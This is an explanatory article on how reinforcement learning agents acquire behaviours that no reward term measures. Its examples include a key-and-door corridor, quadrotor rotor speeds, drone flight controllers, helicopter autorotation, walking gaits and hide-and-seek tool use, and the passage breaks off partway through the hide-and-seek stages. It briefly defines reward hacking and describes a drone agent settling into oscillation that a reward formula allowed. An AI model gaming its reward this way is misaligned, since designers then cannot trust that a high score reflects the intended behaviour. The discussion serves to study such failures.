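# Unrewarded behaviours in reinforcement learning agents: how they arise and what they show about learned goals

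## Reward, value and behaviour that no reward term mentions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. Engineers use it to train robot controllers, game-playing programs and language models. Agents usually end up doing much that the reward doesn't measure. For example, a simulated aircraft rewarded only for holding its position may also learn to hold its rotor speeds steady. This behaviour may be only a by-product of increasing the reward, or the trained controller may have come to pursue it as a goal in itself. The difference matters when the controller meets conditions that training did not include.

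### A robot, a key and a door

In a simple example, a robot starts on square 3 of a corridor of five squares, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. There is a key on square 1 and a locked door just beyond square 5. At each step the robot can move left, move right, pick up the key if it is on the same square, or unlock the door if it is on square 5 with the key. Going through the door earns a reward of 1 and ends the attempt, called an episode. Every other step earns 0.

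The *state* is a complete description of the situation: the robot's square, the whereabouts of the key, and whether the door is still locked. An *action* is one of the four moves. The *policy*, or controller, is the rule that maps what the robot observes to what it does; in most current systems a neural network embodies this rule, and training adjusts the network's weights. The *reward function* is the rule that hands out the 1 and the 0s. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and training aims to increase it. Later rewards usually count for less:

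return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. OpenAI's introductory guide, *Part 1*, gives two reasons for discounting: a reward now is worth more than the same reward later, and without a discount an infinite sum of rewards may not be finite.

The quickest solution takes nine actions: two moves left, the pick-up, four moves right, the unlocking and the step through the door. The only reward, 1, comes on the ninth action and is discounted eight times, so with γ = 0.9 the return from the start is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43.

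The *value function* gives the return the agent can expect from a given state if it follows a given policy from there on. The values for a policy that takes the quickest route are as follows.

| State | Actions still needed | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Square 5, door unlocked | 1 | 1.000 |
| Square 5, key in hand, door locked | 2 | 0.900 |
| Square 3, key in hand | 4 | 0.729 |
| Square 1, key in hand | 6 | 0.590 |
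| Square 1, key on the floor | 7 | 0.531 |
| Square 3, key on the floor (the start) | 9 | 0.430 |

Each state's value equals the reward for the next action plus 0.9 times the value of the state that follows. This relation, the Bellman equation, passes value back from the door to the states that lead to it. On square 3, the robot's state has a value of 0.729 with the key and 0.430 without it. Holding the key therefore adds about 0.30, even though the reward function gives no reward for it. The difference also depends on the policy. If the policy had the robot carry the key around without ever going near the door, holding the key would add no value.

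Value is also connected to learning through the *advantage* of an action, which is how much better the action is, in expected return, than the policy's average action in that state. In symbols, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of state s and Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a there and following the policy afterwards. Suppose a half-trained robot on square 1 picks up the key half the time and then heads straight for the door. The other half of the time, it wanders off for good and earns nothing. Picking up the key has an expected return of 0.531 and the average action has half that, 0.266, so the advantage is about +0.27 for picking up the key and −0.27 for wandering off. Many training methods make actions with positive advantage more likely, so they will strengthen the pick-up even though no one gave the robot any instruction about keys.

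### What counts as a secondary behaviour

A *secondary behaviour* is a regular feature of a trained policy that no term of the reward function measures. "Regular" excludes a fluke in a single episode. "Measures" has a narrow meaning here, because nearly everything the robot does affects its reward somehow. A term measures a behaviour when its formula contains the behaviour or a quantity computed from it. The door term contains only the event of going through the door. The key affects that event because it opens the lock, but it does not appear in the formula.

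A behaviour is therefore secondary only relative to a reward function. Researchers have used the key-and-door task both with and without rewards for intermediate steps. The Farama Foundation maintains a standard version that rewards only success, at 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed), so a faster solution gets a higher reward and picking up the key gets none. *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021) compares two schemes. Both give 10 for reaching the end, and one adds 2 for each key picked up or door opened. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) gives 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.4 for unlocking the door, and about 0.01 for each step towards the current target, so even walking to the key has its own reward term. The same robot could make the same journey under all of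 these schemes, but fetching the key would be secondary only under those with no reward term for it.

The phrase has an older and narrower use in robotics. *Reinforcement Learning in a Neurally Controlled Robot Using Dopamine Modulated STDP* (2015) describes a secondary behaviour as one that gives no direct reward but can lead to reward when another behaviour follows it. For example, the robot drives towards food containers and can then collect the food inside them. This description covers the key example but leaves out habits that lead to no reward at all, which are common in trained policies.

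### Required, favoured and incidental

We can sort secondary behaviours by comparing, for each one, the best return among policies that show it with the best return among policies that do not.

A behaviour is *required* if every policy with close to the maximum return shows it. Picking up a key is required in the corridor, since the best return is 0.43 with it and 0 without it.

We can add a second key that opens the same lock but hangs on a hook above the first, so that lifting it takes two actions instead of one. The best return with the loose key is still 0.43, and with the hooked key it is 0.9⁹, about 0.39. Taking the loose key is a *favoured* behaviour, meaning that it raises the return but the robot could do something else instead and lose little. Using the hooked key loses a tenth of the maximum return, so whether taking the loose key is favoured or required depends on the tolerance,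 the largest loss we count as small. It is favoured if the tolerance is a fifth of the maximum return, but required if the tolerance is a twentieth. Anyone who claims that a behaviour is required should therefore state the tolerance they used.

An *incidental* behaviour makes no difference to the return. If the robot has two grippers and always carries the key in the left one, the best return is 0.43 whichever gripper it uses. OpenAI notes that several actions can tie for the highest expected return, in which case an optimal policy may pick any of them. The robot's preference for the left gripper must therefore come from something other than the return, such as the network's random starting weights or chance events during early exploration.

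A trained policy can also have habits that lower its return, such as a wasted trip to the door before it fetches the key. These are faults that training has not yet removed, and they fall outside all three kinds.

An agent may fail to learn a behaviour even when a reward depends on it. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (2021) describes a three-phase version of the task. The agent starts in a room with a key, then collects apples for immediate reward, and finally reaches a door that gives a reward of 5 if the agent took the key. A standard agent trained with the IMPALA algorithm learned to collect the apples but did not consistently pick up the key. An agent with an added mechanism for linking rewards to much earlier states learned to do both.

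*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) shows how such a failure can happen. In its variant of the task, the ten apples are worth either 1 or 10 each, depending on luck, for a total of 10 or 100, while the key and door together add 1. For an agent that gathers every apple but never takes the key, the estimated advantage of fetching the key is 46 in a lucky episode and −44 in an unlucky one. The estimates for leaving the key are 45 and −45. The key's true contribution is therefore only 1, which is hard to detect when luck shifts the estimates by 90. The comparison of best returns shows which policy is better in this task, but not how easily an agent will learn it.

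### Three awkward cases

Designers sometimes discourage a behaviour by ending the episode when it occurs. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that learns to return an aircraft to level flight from a dangerous attitude. The reward scores errors in bank angle and flight-path angle and penalises abrupt commands. It has no term for the load on the aircraft, but the episode ends if that load falls below −2g. With this rule, the agent learned to correct the flight path while banked between 90 and 270 degrees and then roll level, and this order kept its exposure to negative g minimal.

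That behaviour counts as secondary. The stopping rule acts through the return. An agent that would have gone on earning 1 per step, at a discount of 0.9, loses rewards worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10 when the episode ends. If each step gave a negative reward instead, ending early would raise the return, and the same rule would encourage the violation. A fixed penalty for dropping below −2g would have made the violation part of the reward formula, so avoiding it would no longer count as secondary. Anyone can check this distinction by reading the reward function, though it may seem too fine because both designs could produce the same flying. The comparison of best returns still shows how strong the incentive is.

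Tiny weights pose the opposite problem. Suppose the corridor's designer adds a reward of 0.001 for picking up the key. The pick-up is then no longer secondary, because it has its own reward term. But that term contributes only 0.0008 to a return of 0.43, about a fifth of one per cent, and the door still provides practically all of the incentive. A sensible check is to delete the term and compare the best returns again. Weights can matter a great deal. In the aircraft study, a heavier penalty on rapid changes of command made the agent's actions smoother, and too heavy a penalty made it stop acting altogether.

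Some behaviours predate reward training. The agent copied them from human demonstrations or learned them in pretraining, the stage at which a language model learns to predict text. They count as secondary if they persist in the trained policy and no reward term measures them, and they may be of any of the three kinds. Their persistence is weak evidence that they help, because many training schemes also penalise the policy for drifting from its starting point, which can preserve useless habits along with useful ones. If designers include a measure of resemblance to the demonstrations in the reward, the copied behaviour no longer counts as secondary, because a reward term now measures it.

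### Learning without reward, and the word "emergent"

Unrewarded behaviour is easy to confuse with learning without reward. In experiments by the psychologists Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman, rats explored a maze with no food in it, and their performance improved abruptly once food appeared. The rats had learned the layout before there was any reward for using it, which Tolman called latent learning.

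Unlike the rats, the corridor robot is trained with a reward throughout, though that reward omits the key. Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report a case closer to the rats in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*. They trained language models on the models' own answers, with the advantage of every answer fixed at 1, so that right and wrong answers counted equally. The average score of one Llama model with 8 billion parameters on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 9.4 to 22.3 per cent; training with rewards took it to 40.6. Their theoretical explanation assumes that the answers the model is already more likely to give tend to be better, so the unrewarded training may draw out ability gained in pretraining. That phase had no reward function, so there are no rewards to compare when sorting behaviour into required, favoured and incidental.

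"Emergent" causes more confusion, because writers use it to mean at least three things: that the designer did not plan a behaviour, that no reward term mentions it, or that it was absent early in training. A behaviour can fit one of these meanings without fitting the others. The designer of the corridor put the key there expecting the robot to fetch it, although no reward term mentions keys and an untrained robot ignores them. In *RL STaR Platform* (2020), a simulated robot is rewarded for progress towards waypoints and penalised in proportion to its rate of turn. The learning curve shows that the robot masters the main task first and can still reduce its penalties later. A reduction in needless turning may therefore appear late, even though it is both planned and rewarded.

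A behaviour with no term in the reward function a designer wrote can still follow from a quantity that the algorithm maximises. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, studied an algorithm that explores effectively with no external reward, only a single goal state to reach. They proved, under an assumption about how the algorithm's learned representations line up, that its policy maximises an implicit reward, which is the similarity between the representation of a visited state and that of the goal. Before the agent finds the goal, training lowers this similarity for places it has already searched, which pushes it elsewhere. In what follows, "secondary" means only that a behaviour has no term in the reward function.

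Many secondary behaviours look intended, but that is the observer's judgement. The same judgement separates a welcome side behaviour from reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. An observer cannot tell the two apart from the return alone. Purposeful behaviour also does not show that the network is a learned optimiser, one that itself searches over options according to some objective. *Breaking Habits* (2025) gives a corridor example similar to the one above, with positions 0 to 6, the key near one end and the door at the other. In training the agent always starts at position 2 and collects the key before heading for the door, so by position 3 it can ignore whether it holds the key and go by its location alone. To an observer, it seems to know that it needs the key. If the same agent starts at position 6 without the key, it will try to go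 right and open the door.

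## What a position reward implies for rotor speeds

Suppose the aircraft that holds its position, and perhaps its rotor speeds too, is a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors spaced around a frame), and its reward at each step is minus its distance from a fixed point. The reward has no term for rotor speed, so any regularity in the speeds would be secondary. The physics of hovering determines how much return the aircraft would lose without that regularity, and therefore whether the regularity is required, favoured or incidental. This is a theoretical derivation, and none of the flight studies below reports a quadrotor that learned steady rotor speeds without some reward for them.

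### Hovering at unequal speeds

A rotor turning at ω radians per second pushes upwards with a force of about k × ω², where k depends on the blades. Number the rotors 1 to 4 around the frame, so that 1 sits opposite 3 and 2 sits opposite 4. The equations of motion in Kleppinger (2021), *Comparison of Traditional Optimal Control Methodologies to Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a thesis on a simulated drone of about 1 kg, give three conditions for a level hover:

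- total thrust equals weight: k(ω₁² + ω₂² + ω₃² + ω₄²) = mg
- nothing tips the craft forwards or backwards: ω₁ = ω₃
- nothing tips it sideways: ω₂ = ω₄

With a mass of 1 kg and k = 0.00001 N s², four equal speeds satisfy these conditions at ω = √(9.81 ÷ 0.00004), or about 495 rad/s. Other speeds also work, because three conditions cannot fix four speeds. For example, rotors 1 and 3 could run at 520 rad/s and rotors 2 and 4 at 469 rad/s. The first pair would lift 5.41 N and the second 4.40 N, which again total the weight of 9.81 N.

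The difference affects the craft's heading. Rotors 1 and 3 turn one way and rotors 2 and 4 the other, and air drag on each rotor twists the frame in the direction opposite to that rotor's spin. The net twist about the vertical axis, called the yaw torque, is proportional to ω₁² − ω₂² + ω₃² − ω₄². It is zero when all four speeds are equal, but not when one pair spins at 520 and the other at 469. If each newton of thrust brings 0.015 N m of drag torque, and the craft's moment of inertia about the vertical axis is 0.02 kg m², the craft completes its first full turn in about four seconds and keeps turning faster until air resistance balances the yaw torque. Its thrust still points straight up, so its centre stays in place.

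In still air, then, equal rotor speeds are incidental under a position reward. But in wind, the craft has to tilt towards a fixed compass direction to counter sideways drift, and if the frame is spinning, different rotors have to produce that tilt as it turns. A fast enough spin would make this hard to do well. Training with gusts could therefore give the agent some reason to stop spinning, which would favour equal average speeds. A penalty on turning would supply the missing fourth condition directly.

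### How far a ripple moves the craft

Rotor speeds can be equal without being steady. Suppose all four rotors speed up and slow down together 50 times a second, so that total thrust swings above and below its average by 20% of the craft's weight. A controller that issues a hundred commands a second can produce this ripple by alternating between a high and a low command.

A smooth ripple of frequency f gives an acceleration that peaks at 0.2g, and the resulting movement has an amplitude of

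0.2g ÷ (2πf)²

At 50 Hz the movement is 1.96 ÷ 98,700 metres, or about 0.02 mm. The calculation ignores motor lag, which would reduce the movement further. *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* (Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues, 2017) reports a steady error of 1.3 cm for a network trained to fly to a chosen point, about 650 times larger than this movement.

The displacement falls with the square of the ripple's frequency. The same swing in thrust moves the craft 5 cm either way at 1 Hz but only 2 mm at 5 Hz. A position reward therefore discourages slow variation in thrust but has almost no effect on fast variation, and it has no effect at all on some patterns. If one diagonal pair of rotors speeds up while the other slows down by the right amount, total thrust doesn't change and the craft only turns slightly about its vertical axis.

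Suppressing a 50 Hz ripple in total thrust is strictly favoured, because it raises the return by a tiny amount, but for any sensible tolerance it can be treated as incidental. A benefit this small would be unlikely to have much effect in a noisy training process. If a position-only agent did learn steady rotor speeds, something else would probably be the cause, as with the corridor robot's preference for its left gripper.

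"Steady" here means without needless variation, rather than constant. On the real drone, Hwangbo and colleagues noticed that the rotor speed needed to hover kept changing, partly because the battery level and weight distribution changed. A controller that held one speed would have let the drone drift away from its target position.

### What an energy term would add

A designer might also subtract energy use from the reward. The torque needed to turn a rotor against the air grows with the square of its speed, and power is torque times speed, so power grows with the cube of speed, or with thrust to the power 1.5.

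That curve bends upwards, so the extra power at the high point of a ripple exceeds the saving at the low point. If thrust jumps between 1.2 and 0.8 times its average, spending equal time at each, the average power is

(1.2^1.5 + 0.8^1.5) ÷ 2 ≈ 1.015

times the steady value, or 1.5% more. The same reasoning applies to unequal speeds. Hovering with pairs at 520 and 469 rad/s takes about 0.4% more power than hovering with all four at 495. An energy term would therefore favour both steadiness and equality, though neither appears in its formula.

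The 1.5% covers only the work done against the air. Speeding up a rotor also takes energy, which the motor may waste as heat when it slows the rotor again. To alternate between those two levels of thrust, a rotor must alternate between about 443 and 542 rad/s. For a light rotor with a moment of inertia of 0.00001 kg m², each cycle takes about half a joule. With four rotors cycling at 50 Hz and no energy recovered, this adds nearly 100 W, while the whole hover needs only about 73 W at the rotor shafts under the drag figure assumed above. Real motors might not manage such large, rapid changes in speed, but if they did, most of the extra energy would probably go into repeatedly accelerating the rotors.

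### Motor oscillation on a real drone

Work on real drones supports the concern about power. Neuroflight is a framework from Boston University for training neural networks in simulation and loading them onto racing drones. Its networks make the drone roll, pitch and yaw at the rates a pilot asks for, which is a lower-level task than holding a position. In *Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch (2019) started with rewards for reducing the error in those rates and found that the trained policy needed additional rewards to transfer to hardware.

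Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, set out the resulting reward. It had five parts:

- a reward for reducing the error since the previous step
- a penalty of 100 times the largest change in any motor command since the previous step, with commands running from 0 to 1
- a reward of up to 1,000 for low motor output while the error stayed within a threshold
- a huge penalty for commands above the maximum
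- an equally huge penalty for switching a motor off during a manoeuvre

Training thus explicitly rewarded steady motor commands, and the controllers were smooth in simulation. But on the real drone, the best agent's motor commands oscillated strongly, with a peak at around 330 Hz, which heated the motors and drained the battery. Only one of dozens of trained agents was controllable in real flight, and Mysore and colleagues had to limit their tests of it because the motors overheated.

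A good tracking score could coexist with this partly because fast ripples have little effect on rates of rotation. The effect shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ f, though more slowly than the effect on position. Suppose two opposite rotors on the 1 kg craft ripple against each other by 20% of their hover thrust, on arms of 0.2 m, with a moment of inertia of 0.01 kg m². At 50 Hz the craft rocks at up to 3.6 degrees per second. At 330 Hz it rocks at up to about 0.5 degrees per second, a tenth of the Neuroflight agent's average in-flight error of 5.19 degrees per second.

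Mysore and colleagues blamed the reward, which they thought was too finely tuned to the simulator and had terms that worked against each other and differed in size by orders of magnitude. They replaced it with three penalties: one for error in the rotation rates, one for any change in each motor's command, and one for departing from 34% thrust, the average they observed in a stable hover. They turned each penalty into a score between 0 and 1 and combined the scores with a geometric mean, so that a controller could not make up for one bad score with two good ones. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.46.

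A PID controller, the standard feedback method, computes corrections from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change. In flight, their agents compared with a tuned PID controller and the Neuroflight agent as follows.

| Measure in real flight | Neuroflight | Successor | PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tracking error (degrees per second) | 5.19 | 4.20 | 5.01 |
| Average current (amps) | 22.87 | 5.86 | 8.07 |
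| Peak frequency of motor oscillation (Hz) | 330 | 130 | not given |

The Neuroflight agent drew almost four times as much current as its successor, but its tracking error was only about a quarter larger. A score based on tracking alone would hardly have distinguished a controller that overheats its motors from one that doesn't.

The improvement cannot be attributed entirely to the new penalties, because the comparison rests on a single Neuroflight agent and Mysore and colleagues changed two other things at the same time. Neuroflight's networks received only the tracking error and its latest change as inputs, so they were penalised for departing from a previous command that they were not given. The successor's networks received that command as an input. Their training targets also varied continuously, as a pilot's commands do, whereas Neuroflight's jumped to a new value, stayed there for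 a few seconds and returned to zero.

Preliminary results also suggested that longer training in simulation made the successor's motor commands noisier on the real drone. Mysore and colleagues interpreted this as overfitting to the simulator and stopped training early. So even rewarding steadiness directly ensures it only in the conditions where the agent is trained.

### What published rewards contain

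Testing the derivation would require a quadrotor rewarded for position alone, but published designs tend to reward other things too. The table adds a controller by Molchanov and colleagues, whose reward Mysore and colleagues summarise.

| Controller | Main target | Terms that bear on motor commands | Terms that bear on yaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwangbo and colleagues, 2017 | Distance from a point | A small penalty, probably on the size of the action | Rate of turn, but not heading |
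| Molchanov and colleagues | Position, velocity and rates of rotation | Acceleration of the craft | Rate of turn |
| Neuroflight, 2019 | Rates of rotation | Changes, high output, excessive commands, switching off | Error in rate of turn |
| Mysore and colleagues, 2020 | Rates of rotation | Changes, distance from 34% thrust | Error in rate of turn |
| Kleppinger, 2021 | Improvement in rates of rotation | Excessive commands, inaction, rapid oscillation | Unclear |

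The habit extends beyond quadrotors: the 2026 upset-recovery agent described earlier also had a penalty on abrupt commands.

The design by Hwangbo and colleagues comes closest to a pure position reward. The penalty at each step was 0.004 times the distance from the target, plus much smaller multiples of velocity (0.0005), rate of rotation (0.0003) and a quantity *a* (0.0002). The paper does not define *a* beside the formula. It mostly uses the letter for the action and once for acceleration, and a thrust ripple would be penalised in either case.

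For the 50 Hz ripple, the velocity penalty is about forty times the position penalty, because the craft moves a tiny distance but does so quickly. If *a* is the action, measured in newtons of thrust, its penalty is around 2,500 times the position penalty. So even in a reward dominated by distance, nearly all the pressure towards steady rotors would come from the small velocity and action terms.

Some of the steadiness was also built in. Hwangbo and colleagues added a fixed thrust that cancelled gravity, so the rotors would push equally, and hard enough to hover, even if the network output zero. They also added the output of a simple attitude controller to stabilise learning. This controller was too weak to fly the drone alone, but it gently pulled the drone towards a reference heading, which was not part of the reward. Seeing this drone hover with steady rotors and a constant heading would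 therefore not show that it had learned either behaviour from a position reward.

The main reward in Kleppinger has a different gap. It equals the previous step's squared rates of rotation minus the current ones, so the agent gains whenever it slows its rotation. When the rewards are added up over an episode without discounting, all the squared rates cancel except the first and last. An agent that rocks between 0 and 0.5 rad/s loses 0.25 each time it speeds up and earns 0.25 each time it slows down. Kleppinger noticed that the formula allowed constant oscillation around the target and added a penalty for rapid switching between two values, a state the algorithm tended to settle into.

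In 2,000 simulated runs, the trained agent reached its smallest roll error in 0.22 seconds on average, compared with 0.42 for a PID controller, but it overshot and could not eliminate the last 0.2 rad/s or so of error. Kleppinger attributes this to the agent drawing each command at random from a learned distribution that stayed wide. Agents sample this way during training in order to explore. Unsteady motors can therefore result from randomness that the agent never learned to reduce, and need not serve any purpose.

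That thesis neither confirms nor refutes the prediction that a quadrotor with no reward for yaw may turn freely, because it is inconsistent about whether yaw was rewarded. A caption describes yaw as left out of the reward and technically uncontrolled, but the reward formula includes the yaw rate along with roll and pitch. The thesis also gives settling times only for roll and pitch.

Rewarding yaw seemed to make the agents trained by Mysore and colleagues favour accurate yaw, sometimes at the expense of roll and pitch. A request for a large change in yaw rate occasionally jolted the craft about its other axes, but the pilot recovered quickly and did not consider this a major issue.

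### Landing a helicopter without an engine

Rotor speed matters far more after the engine fails. The helicopter can then descend by autorotation, in which air flowing up through the rotor keeps the blades turning. Just before touchdown, the pilot uses the energy stored in the spinning blades to cushion the landing.

Kopşa (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning Control for Autorotation of a Simple Point-Mass Helicopter Model*, trained an agent to do this in a simulation of the OH-58A, a light single-rotor helicopter. The model's rotor has a moment of inertia of 436.71 kg m² and a normal speed of 37.07 rad/s, so it stores

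½ × 436.71 × 37.07² ≈ 300,000 joules

The helicopter has a mass of 1,361 kg, and falling 22 m would release the same amount of energy.

In the thesis's energy equation, once the engine stops, the rotor loses energy at the same rate as it needs power. By the same equations, hovering takes about 160 kW, which would use up 300 kJ in less than two seconds. To slow this loss, the pilot lowers the collective lever, which reduces the angle of all the blades together. The helicopter sinks, and the upward flow of air reduces the power the rotor needs until the air is driving it.

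Thrust grows with the square of rotor speed, and the blades stall if they are loaded too heavily. At normal speed, the modelled rotor can lift about 2.4 times the helicopter's weight before stalling. At 65% of normal speed, it can only just support the weight, with no thrust to spare for slowing the descent. An agent that lets the rotor run down too early therefore cannot land softly. Managing rotor speed is required under a reward for soft landings, unlike the quadrotor's steady speeds.

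Whether it is also a secondary behaviour depends on the full reward. The thesis's abstract describes the reward as the negative of a weighted sum of squared speeds at touchdown. The chapter that defines the reward adds four terms, which penalise sinking faster than 10 m/s, loading the blades beyond their stall limit, tilting the rotor more than 30 degrees, and letting rotor speed rise above 110% or fall below 70% of normal. So the reward directly penalises rotor speed only outside that range.

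The band is wide enough that the rotor's stored energy changes by about 216 kJ between the lower and upper limits, equivalent to 16 m of height, and no reward term depends on when the agent saves or uses that energy. The penalty outside the band is moderate. One second spent 5 rad/s below the lower limit reduces the reward by a total of 0.05, whereas hitting the ground at a vertical speed of 10 m/s reduces it by about 0.76. Removing the penalty would probably change little, because the agent would still need to land softly, but the proper test would be to retrain it without the penalty.

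Within the band, the agent managed rotor speed much as a pilot would. In one test the engine failed at a height of 40 m and a forward speed of 5 m/s. The agent lowered the collective to slow the loss of rotor speed, gained forward speed and let the helicopter sink at up to 11 m/s. It then flared, tilting the rotor backwards, which slows the helicopter and feeds energy into the rotor, and raised the collective to prevent the rotor from overspeeding. Finally it raised the collective further, using the rotor's stored energy to cushion the touchdown, and rotor speed fell. When the engine failed at the same height but at 20 m/s, the agent kept rotor speed within a limited range without cutting the collective sharply, and began its flare after four seconds.

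The second landing met Kopşa's standard of less than 3 m/s horizontally and 1 m/s vertically. The first touched down too fast vertically and was the only failure among six detailed tests. It also started with the least total energy from height, forward speed and rotor spin, about 0.85 million joules compared with at least 1.1 million for each of the others. In 2,500 random tests at the same weight, the share of successful landings rose from 2% after 100,000 training episodes to 84% after 200,000 and nearly 95% after two million.

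The reward had no term for a flare, and Kopşa stresses that the agent had no prior knowledge of the manoeuvre and no guidance on when to perform it. In *Reinforcement Learning Based Methods for Generating Helicopter Autorotation Trajectories* (2026), Joseph, Mohan and colleagues solved the landing problem with both reinforcement learning and optimal control, which involves no learning and computes the best path directly from the equations of motion. The two methods produced comparable trajectories, as one would expect if the task itself largely determines how to land. There is therefore little need to suppose that the learned controller has a separate aim of looking after its rotor.

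The agent in Kopşa did not protect rotor speed for its own sake either. In every detailed test, it could have kept more rotor speed by lowering the collective further just after the engine failed. Kopşa suggests tightening the limits in the reward if designers want closer control.

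## Skills learned from simple rewards in simulated bodies and games

The helicopter agent learned to flare without a reward for it because there are few other ways to land softly with the engine off. In several well-known experiments, the reward likewise has only a few terms, and the body, the terrain or an opponent rules out most of the easy ways to earn it. To see how much the reward contributed in each case, we also need to know what else the designers supplied.

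### Jumping and crouching on obstacle courses

By 2017, researchers who trained simulated bodies to walk usually tuned the reward by hand until it produced the movement they wanted. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, kept the reward simple and made the landscape difficult instead. The simplest of their three bodies was a two-legged walker that could not move sideways. Its reward at each step was

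10v + 0.5u − |h − 1.2| − 0.1c

where v is forward speed, u is how upright the torso is (from −1 to 1), h is the torso's height above the feet, and c is the sum of the squared commands to the joints. The walker also lost 10 whenever h was below 0.3. A four-legged body had a similar reward without the height terms. A humanoid earned its forward speed up to a cap, usually 4 m/s, plus 0.02 per step, minus small penalties for effort, speed and straying from the centre of the track. Its episodes ended if its head came too close to its feet or, in other runs, to the ground.

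None of these formulas includes a term for obstacles. A program generated a new course for every episode, with hurdles, gaps, raised platforms, walls to weave between and rough ground. The agents also received measurements of the terrain. The walker's measurements covered 50 points, from 2 m behind it to 8 m ahead.

The walker learned to jump over gaps, clear hurdles nearly as tall as itself and crouch under platforms. It learned these skills consistently across random seeds, which set a run's starting weights and chance events. The four-legged body learned to turn left and right around walls, and to distinguish obstacles it had to climb from those it could go around.

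The walker must jump over gaps to earn a high reward. If it stops at the edge and stands upright, it earns at most 0.5 per step, whereas moving at 1 m/s adds 10. The reward may favour jumping hurdles and crouching without requiring them, because the walker could climb a hurdle instead, or jump onto a platform rather than pass under it.

The walker's reward formula includes the torso's height above the feet, so crouching is not strictly a secondary behaviour. The height term discourages crouching only weakly. Lowering the torso from 1.2 to 0.8 reduces the reward by 0.4 per step, which the walker can recover by moving 0.04 m/s faster. A jump lifts the torso and feet together, so no term measures it, apart from a small penalty if the walker tucks up its legs.

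The courses also affected how easily the agents learned. Reward can strengthen a jump only after the agent has cleared an obstacle by chance, which almost never happens if every hurdle is tall. A walker trained on hurdles that grew taller along the course improved faster than one that met tall and short hurdles in random order.

Humanoids trained with identical settings developed quite different gaits. Some gaits performed worse than others, which suggests that training had settled on an inferior solution in those cases. When different gaits performed equally well, the choice between them was incidental.

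The evidence for these skills is mostly video and time-lapse images of representative agents. The graphs plot return, which would not show whether an agent jumped or climbed.

### Animal-like gaits from an energy penalty

Four years later, Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, applied a similar idea to a real robot, the Unitree A1, which has four legs and weighs about 12 kg. They trained a separate policy in simulation for each of three target speeds. The reward at each step was

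20 × target − 20 × |speed − target| − 0.04 × power − (sideways speed)² − (turning rate)²

The first term is a bonus for staying up. Power is torque times joint speed, summed over the robot's twelve motors. An episode lasted up to ten seconds and ended early if the torso dropped below 0.28 m, rolled more than about 23 degrees or pitched more than about 11 degrees. These rules excluded crawling and steep leaning, but neither they nor the reward specified the order in which the feet touch the ground.

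A different gait appeared at each speed. The table compares each policy's simulated energy use per metre with that of a conventional controller that follows a fixed sequence of footfalls.

| Target speed (m/s) | Gait learned | Energy per metre, learned | Energy per metre, conventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.375 | Walk, one foot after another | 30.7 | 87.0 |
| 0.9 | Trot, diagonal legs together | 41.2 | 77.2 |
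| 1.5 | Bounce, all four feet roughly together | 90.7 | 93.9 |

The conventional controller is not designed to save energy when it swings a leg, so some of the difference was to be expected. Foot sensors recorded the same contact sequences on the real robot as in simulation.

The reward favours these gaits but doesn't require them. Fu and colleagues programmed all three into the conventional controller and found that each was efficient over only part of the speed range. A robot using the wrong gait could still travel at the target speed and lose only some of its return. If the walking figures are in joules, the conventional controller's extra energy use would lower the reward by about 0.8 per step, roughly an eighth of the learned walk's reward.

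When Fu and colleagues removed the energy term, every policy took rapid tapping steps, which could burn out a real robot's motors. The racing drones described earlier had a similar fault. With the energy term in place, several quantities that designers often penalise, such as foot slip and abrupt changes in torque, fell during training without any penalty of their own.

The energy term alone was not enough, however. On perfectly flat ground, all ten training runs ended in unstable, unnatural gaits. The regular gaits appeared only when the ground was slightly uneven, and rougher ground produced irregular stepping. The flat-ground result supports Heess and colleagues' emphasis on terrain. But the tapping shows that varied terrain cannot replace a penalty on effort, which Heess and colleagues had included in all three of their rewards.

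Biologists compare gaits across body sizes with the Froude number, v² ÷ gh, where v is speed, g is gravitational acceleration and h is hip height. The robot's values were 0.059, 0.316 and 1.110, close to the 0.05, 0.30 and 1.10 at which sheep change gait. This match is weaker evidence of similarity to animals than it looks, because the Froude number depends only on speed and hip height, and the researchers chose the speeds. The informative result is the gait that emerged from training at each speed.

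An agent can also fail to learn the gait its reward favours. When Fu and colleagues trained a single policy for all speeds, it learned only to walk and trot, and it trotted at high speed even though this wasted energy. They obtained all three gaits by first training the network to imitate the three separate policies, so that version learned from demonstrations as well as reward.

### Tool use in hide-and-seek

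In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) used opponents to make the task harder. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers played in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, every hider received a reward of 1 if the seekers could see no hiders and −1 if they could see any. The seekers received the opposite. Agents lost 10 for straying too far outside the play area. An episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers could not move and no agent received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

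No reward term measured contact with boxes or ramps. But the designers had given the agents one action for grabbing the nearest object and another for locking it in place, and only the team that locked an object could unlock it. The agents trained against each other, and their strategies developed in six stages:

- at first, hiders ran away and seekers chased them
- after about 25 million episodes, hiders pushed boxes together or against walls and locked them to form shelters
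- after another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get into the shelters
- 10 million episodes later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there
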